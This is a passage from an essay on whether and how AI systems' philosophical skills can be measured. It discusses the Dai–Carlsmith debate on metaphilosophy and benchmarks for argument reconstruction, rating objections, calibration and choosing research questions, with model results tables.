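Carlsmith thinks this asks for too much too early. A good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, decision theory and which beings matter morally, but people don't need those answers, or even a procedure for finding them, before they build advanced AI. They need to take the next few steps well, and he points out that people have never known the whole path in advance. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, he suggested that people who may be deeply confused can at least leave later generations better placed to answer these questions. In Chisholm's terms, he is closer to a particularist. He would start from clearly bad behaviour and work outward, whereas Dai wants an answer to question B before people entrust much to machines.

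There may be no correct way to do philosophy. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspected as much, and thought that people only learn to think well through constant feedback from reality, for instance by building a company. Dai accepted that this might be true and wished that more people would study the possibility. Another commenter argued that it would make work on metaphilosophy more urgent, because if there is no right method for smarter systems to discover, people have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand philosophical questions over to those systems.

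Dai and Carlsmith disagree mainly about which mistakes people will be able to correct. If an AI system gives bad advice about personal identity, philosophers can argue against it later, and Carlsmith's standard seems high enough. If the system has slowly changed how people judge arguments, they may never see a reason to object. Manipulation is a mistake of the second kind, so Carlsmith's best example gives some support to Dai's worry, though less to his remedy. In 2023 Dai wrote that he was not making much progress on metaphilosophy by himself, and AI companies have kept developing their systems in the meantime.

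In his January 2026 comment, Dai repeats his worry that AI systems' philosophy will lag behind their other abilities. He first thought that it would be too late to stop once this had happened. Later he saw one narrow way out, if the systems themselves realized that they were bad at philosophy and understood what follows. He expects them to lack this insight by default, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence. A developer could start without choosing among the five definitions, because a system that reverses its verdict when someone rewords the question has a reason to distrust that verdict whichever definition is right.

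## The component skills and how they can be measured

Philosophers who disagree about what philosophy is for can usually agree that someone has misread an argument. Carnap and Williamson would both mark a student down for attacking a premise that Gettier never used. A developer can therefore measure many of the skills philosophy involves without first deciding which definition of competence is right. The table lists seven of these skills.

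| Skill | What it involves | Sample task | How to fail while sounding good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing an argument | Stating the premises and conclusion, including premises the author left out | Set out Gettier's argument | Give a tidy version without his premises about justification |
| Judging an objection | Saying how much damage an objection does | Rate a critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument | Praise a clear objection that is wrong |
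| Drawing distinctions | Separating things that an argument runs together, where the difference matters | Settle whether the man went round the squirrel | Offer two senses to people who disagree about the facts |
| Inventing counterexamples | Describing a case that a theory gets wrong | Refute "a game is an activity done for fun" | Describe a vivid case that the theory gets right |
| Proposing new ideas | Producing a thesis or argument that is both new and worth considering | Suggest a new repair to the definition of knowledge | Give an old repair a new name |
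| Holding calibrated confidence | Being as sure as the reasons warrant | Say how likely a definition is to survive a year of criticism | Hedge every sentence equally |
| Choosing a question | Finding a question that matters and on which progress is possible | Pick one problem about knowledge to spend a month on | Pick one whose answer is predictable |

Recognizing a faulty question and spotting a verbal dispute each draw on several of these skills at once.

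### Reading an argument and applying a theory

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most tests of AI moral reasoning for measuring what a model values. A model could share people's values and still be unable to get from a principle to a verdict. The paper's small benchmark treats moral reasoning as reconstructing arguments, and uses long expositions of three moral theories from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It was tried on twelve leading models. The encyclopedia's careful prose makes the answers easier to mark, but the answers are also easier to remember because these articles are almost certainly in the models' training text. A tester could make the task harder by deleting a premise that an argument needs and checking whether the model points out the gap.

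Judges seldom state their philosophy of law, so readers have to infer it. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, built a benchmark called LePhilBench from 489 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. With a law professor's help, they wrote 14 questions that each contrast two views, for example natural law (law depends on morality) and legal positivism (law depends on social facts, such as what a parliament enacted). Three annotators with legal training answered the questions for 220 opinions and could also choose "hard to say". Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, and the best models agreed with the annotators nearly as often. That is a real achievement, though the standard isn't very exact because the annotators often disagreed with each other.

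In a second task, the model receives the facts of a case, a yes-or-no legal question and a profile of an unnamed judge, and predicts the judge's answer. The profile averages the views that a model found in the judge's earlier opinions. Each case appears twice, once with a judge who sided with the Court and once with a dissenter, and the two correct answers are opposite. A model that ignored the profile would therefore be right exactly half the time.

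| Model | Correct for the Court's side | Correct for the dissenter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89% | 53% | 71% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 80% | 57% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88% | 36% | 62% |
| Average of ten models | 83% | 41% | 62% |

Without a profile, the models sided with the Court 91% of the time. They may have judged its position stronger or memorized the outcomes of the cases. Even with a profile, the models were wrong about most dissenters. But Gemini 3.7 Flash must have been right about both judges in at least 42% of the cases (89 + 53 − 100). In those cases, it gave opposite answers to the same legal question because the profiles differed.

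Zheng and colleagues take results like this as a sign that models can apply legal philosophy. But American judges' views on how to read the constitution tend to go with their politics, so a model could instead guess from the profile that a judge is conservative, predict a conservative vote, and then write a good paragraph about positivism. Cases in which a judge's philosophy and politics favor different votes would distinguish the two explanations.

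### Rating objections

The dataset that contains the Aunt Dahlia argument is probably the most careful test of any of the seven skills. Cooper and colleagues built it on the idea that people can agree about the merits of an argument without agreeing about its conclusion. Few of the big debates in philosophy have ended, yet textbooks are full of arguments that both sides consider important. For example, nobody can look up whether utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, is true. But if a critic says that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite, both sides can agree that this is a problem for the general theory and that it hardly affects a version restricted to finite amounts.

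The dataset has 442 positions, taken from books, blogs, coursework and other sources, and 951 critiques of them, about half of which language models wrote. Raters spent 5 to 15 minutes on a short one and gave it seven scores between 0 and 1:

- centrality: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false;
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true;
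- clarity: whether a careful reader can pin down what it means;
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing;
- single issue: whether it sticks to one point;
- overall: how good it is, all things considered.

The centrality of an attack is roughly the fraction by which an argument's conclusion becomes less likely if the attacked claim is false. Suppose someone argues that a burglar could have got in because the door or the window was open, and gives each an independent 50% chance. The chance that at least one was open is 75%. If the door was locked, that chance falls by a third, to 50%, so an attack on the claim about the door has a centrality of about 1/3. The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength. Raters often can't tell a weak attack on an important claim from a strong attack on an unimportant one, but the product is much the same either way. An appeal to authority,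 such as "Most philosophers reject this", has a strength of 0 even if it is true.

In the Aunt Dahlia argument, the first premise is that she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all her beliefs are true. The sound critique is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, while the other is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest mistakes in the dataset on this argument.

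| Score for the critique of the first premise | Three human raters | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 wrote that the premise is "grammatically descriptive", since it reports what someone believes. That was enough to reach the right conclusion, but Opus 4 then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content", though reporting a belief doesn't commit anyone to it. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing the model a few examples first can make it reason more thoroughly, which prevents some of these mistakes.

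Scores like these are useful only if different people would give similar ones. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and five others rated smaller numbers. In a test, the raters scored 52 critiques separately, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they were told to change a score only for reasons related to the argument. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Most of the disagreement had been about how to interpret a text. On one critique, raters who took opposite views of the conclusion came to agree closely about the critique's strength, as the project requires.

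Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because nobody is unfree unless others interfere with them. The critic compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed her legs just after birth, and finds it strange to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how strange the rater found that implication. Grading arguments instead of conclusions therefore reduces the results' dependence on disputed intuitions but doesn't eliminate it. The six raters also already work on similar problems, so they may share some intuitions.

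### Two ways to score a judge

Cooper and colleagues compare a model's scores with the human scores in two ways. One is a ranking loss, calculated on pairs of critiques of the same position. The loss is 0 if the model orders the pair correctly, the difference between the human overall scores if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it scores the two equally. Mistakes about critiques with similar human scores therefore add little to the loss.

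The rating loss compares the scores themselves. Unless the human found the critique too unclear to assess properly, it is

0.5 × (error in overall score)

\+ 0.2 × (error in centrality × strength)

\+ 0.1 × (error in clarity) + 0.1 × (error in correctness)

\+ 0.05 × (error in dead weight) + 0.05 × (error in single issue).

Opus 4's loss on the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia, measured against Emery Cooper's scores, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, about three times its average. If Opus 4 had given the sound critique 0.95, its ranking loss would have been 0 because the order was right, even though it would have rated both critiques as excellent.

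| Model | Ranking loss | Rating loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.173 | |

The margins of error on the ranking loss are about 0.02, so the order of the top few models means little. But newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, and larger models beat smaller ones, as they do on other tests. This is despite the worry that training models to please people would spoil their judgment.

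Additional reasoning made little difference. In ten comparisons between closely matched models with and without it, the ranking loss improved slightly in six, got worse in three and stayed the same in one. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over. That fits the finding that reasoning models are worse at declining unanswerable questions. But the models without additional reasoning could also write out an analysis before scoring, as Opus 4 did, so the comparisons only test the effect of extra reasoning. The two top models, GPT-5 and o3-pro, are also reasoning models, and neither was compared with a version without reasoning.

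The dataset has some weaknesses as a test. Model-written critiques are mostly weak, and the long ones written by the raters are nearly always strong, so a judge could score well by recognizing the style. Many positions have only one critique, or only bad ones, which leaves little for the ranking loss to measure. The models are also old, with the newest released in August 2025, a month before the manuscript's date. When GPT-5 and a second human rater both scored critiques that Emery Cooper had rated, GPT-5's rating loss was 0.208 and the human's was 0.139. Later models may well have closed that gap, in which case the dataset needs harder arguments.

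A judge that doesn't separate clarity from strength can give high marks to reviews of scientific papers that miss essential concerns. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a model acting as judge gave reviews by GPT and Qwen much higher marks than human reviews. Yet GPT's reviews covered only 46% of the human reviewers' essential concerns, and Qwen's covered 26%. Human reviewers also miss one another's points, so low coverage alone is weak evidence that a review is poor, but the judge's marks didn't reflect it at all. Human raters are susceptible to the same effect. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports that raters comparing a language model with human experts in Oxford-style debates generally scored the model higher on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most matters of substance.

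*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models as reviewers of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All three gave higher marks to the accepted papers, but none reproduced the human reviewers' distinction between papers good enough for a poster and those good enough for a talk. A model judging philosophical objections with the same limitation would recognize bad ones but fail to notice a brilliant one.

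A good philosopher must also answer objections to her own view. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests this by having a model justify its answer to a dilemma and then respond to critical questions about the justification. Two other models judge whether the claims in each response are reasonable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. People review only the cases where the judges disagree, so they miss errors that both judges make, and models from different companies share many errors.

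### Distinctions, counterexamples and new ideas

Opus 4 drew the distinction that the Aunt Dahlia argument requires, between reporting a moral belief and making a moral claim, but then failed to use it. It would have received full marks on a test that only required drawing a relevant distinction. A better test would require verdicts on cases where ignoring the distinction changes the answer, and on cases where the obvious distinction is irrelevant.

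Counterexamples are easier to count, but someone has to weed out the bad ones. At the 32% acceptance rate Claude Opus 4.5 achieved in Drucker and Mahowald's study, a thousand counterexamples would include 680 bad ones. A fair measure would therefore report the share that are valid as well as the number, and count ten variations on the stopped-clock case as one.

New ideas are harder to measure because an idea can be new without being good. The thesis that knowledge is justified true belief acquired on a Tuesday, for example, is probably new but has no merit. Software can show that a thesis isn't original by finding earlier versions in the literature, but someone still has to judge whether an original thesis is any good. Strohmaier, though optimistic about AI in philosophy, says that models struggle to produce really innovative insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points. He adds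 that nobody has yet specialized these systems for philosophical innovation, so the weakness may not be permanent.

### Confidence without an outcome

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the things she calls 80% likely turn out to happen. A standard measure that rewards calibration is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is right 80% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.20. If she says 80% instead, she scores 0.16, without knowing anything more about the world.

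Forecasting questions suit this measure because their answers eventually become known. A system can learn from thousands of results, such as whether a company released a product by June. Even the best forecaster might still be badly calibrated about free will. Forecasters often start from a base rate, such as how often companies meet their deadlines, but theories of free will have no base rate. People who write forecasting questions also define their terms carefully so that nobody can dispute the result, whereas philosophers often argue about the definitions themselves. Most importantly, if a system is 95% sure that Smith lacks knowledge and ought to be only 60% sure, no event will ever show that it was overconfident.

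The ratings of critiques give a rough idea of how well models judge when there are no outcomes to check against. The average overall score in the dataset is a little over 0.3. Cooper and colleagues squared the errors, as the Brier score does, and report that only a few leading models did better than giving every critique that average. The other models could often put critiques in the right order, but their scores were too far from the human ones to be useful without adjustment. Cooper and colleagues don't treat this as a failure of philosophical skill, because it is partly a matter of adjusting the scale, but someone who asks a model how good an objection is gets the unadjusted score.

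In LePhilBench, Zheng and colleagues count a model as overconfident if it picks a side on a judge's philosophy when an annotator chose "hard to say". A tester could also ask a model how likely it is to keep its verdict on a philosophical question after reading the five best objections, then show it the objections and check the prediction. This would reveal a model that misjudges how easily it can be swayed, but not a dogmatic model that correctly predicts it won't change its verdict.

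### Choosing what to ask

*When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) argues that AI provers have worked on problems that mathematicians had already decided were worth solving. If so, the recent successes in mathematics provide little evidence of whether a system could have found those problems itself.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had AI agents choose their own. Two other models reviewed the five resulting papers and gave them average marks out of five of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the main answer was partly predictable from the design of the study. The agents had evidently learned to ask questions that they could answer correctly. An agent with the same habit in philosophy might prove that two definitions of knowledge disagree about some case and never ask whether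 the case matters. (The reviewers were models too, and a model may be a poor judge of which questions matter.)

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses human choices as its standard, comparing research proposals from six language models with the papers that researchers produced in 2026. Two of the models had finished training before 2026 and can't have seen those papers. Human reviewers also assess the proposals, including how feasible they are and how likely to succeed. The comparison is a sensible way to detect proposals that no researcher would bother with. But a system that matched human taste perfectly would also overlook the ideas that researchers overlook. For example, before Gettier published his counterexamples to the justified true belief account of knowledge in 1963, most philosophers weren't looking for any.

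### Whether the parts add up

One reason to measure component skills separately is that people reach philosophical conclusions by building and weighing arguments, so a system that improved at each step ought to reach better conclusions. Clay's Pensatura relies on a similar assumption when it divides an inquiry into separate AI tasks. Developers can also use separate scores to find what to fix, whereas a low mark for an essay doesn't show whether the system misread the argument or chose a dull question.

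But small failures also add up. If a piece of work takes five steps and a system gets each right 90% of the time, all five will be right only 59% of the time. A good judge of objections can check the other steps, and if it catches and corrects half of the mistakes, the chance rises to 77%. This is a good reason to start with judging objections. But a judge can only examine what it is given, so it can't repair an inquiry that left out the important objection or began with the wrong question.

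Gettier's paper suggests that the measurable skills are not enough. Its reconstruction of the old definition is routine, and a student can check the logic. The paper stood out because Gettier looked for a counterexample where hardly anyone else was looking. In 1962, a system could have earned top marks for reconstructing and judging arguments without refuting the definition. Developers also tend to improve whatever they can score, so unmeasured skills may fall further behind even as every published score rises. The philosophers in the three-year study that Weinberg discusses may have had a skill like this in mind when they denied that AI could think philosophically, but nobody can tell without a way to measure it.

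Philosophers have begun to test AI on both component skills and whole essays. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, points to a study of AI's philosophical skills that Daily Nous covered in September 2026 and to the *AI Philosophy Competition*. The competition invited essays on any philosophical topic, written mostly by AI, each with a report on how it was made. David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers are judging the entries and will announce the results at the end of January. Whole essays test the choice of question as well as the other skills, but the judges may reward good prose, and a human entrant may have chosen the topic or picked the best of many drafts. The reports should help show how much of this choosing the entrants did.

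The two kinds of test would be more informative together. Researchers could score a dozen systems on the separate skills, have each write essays without human help, and ask philosophers to rank the essays without telling them which system wrote each one. If the skill scores predicted the ranking well, that would be evidence that these skills together make up the ability to write good philosophy, at least as those philosophers judge it. If two systems had the same scores but one wrote much better philosophy, comparing their essays could reveal a skill missing from the list.
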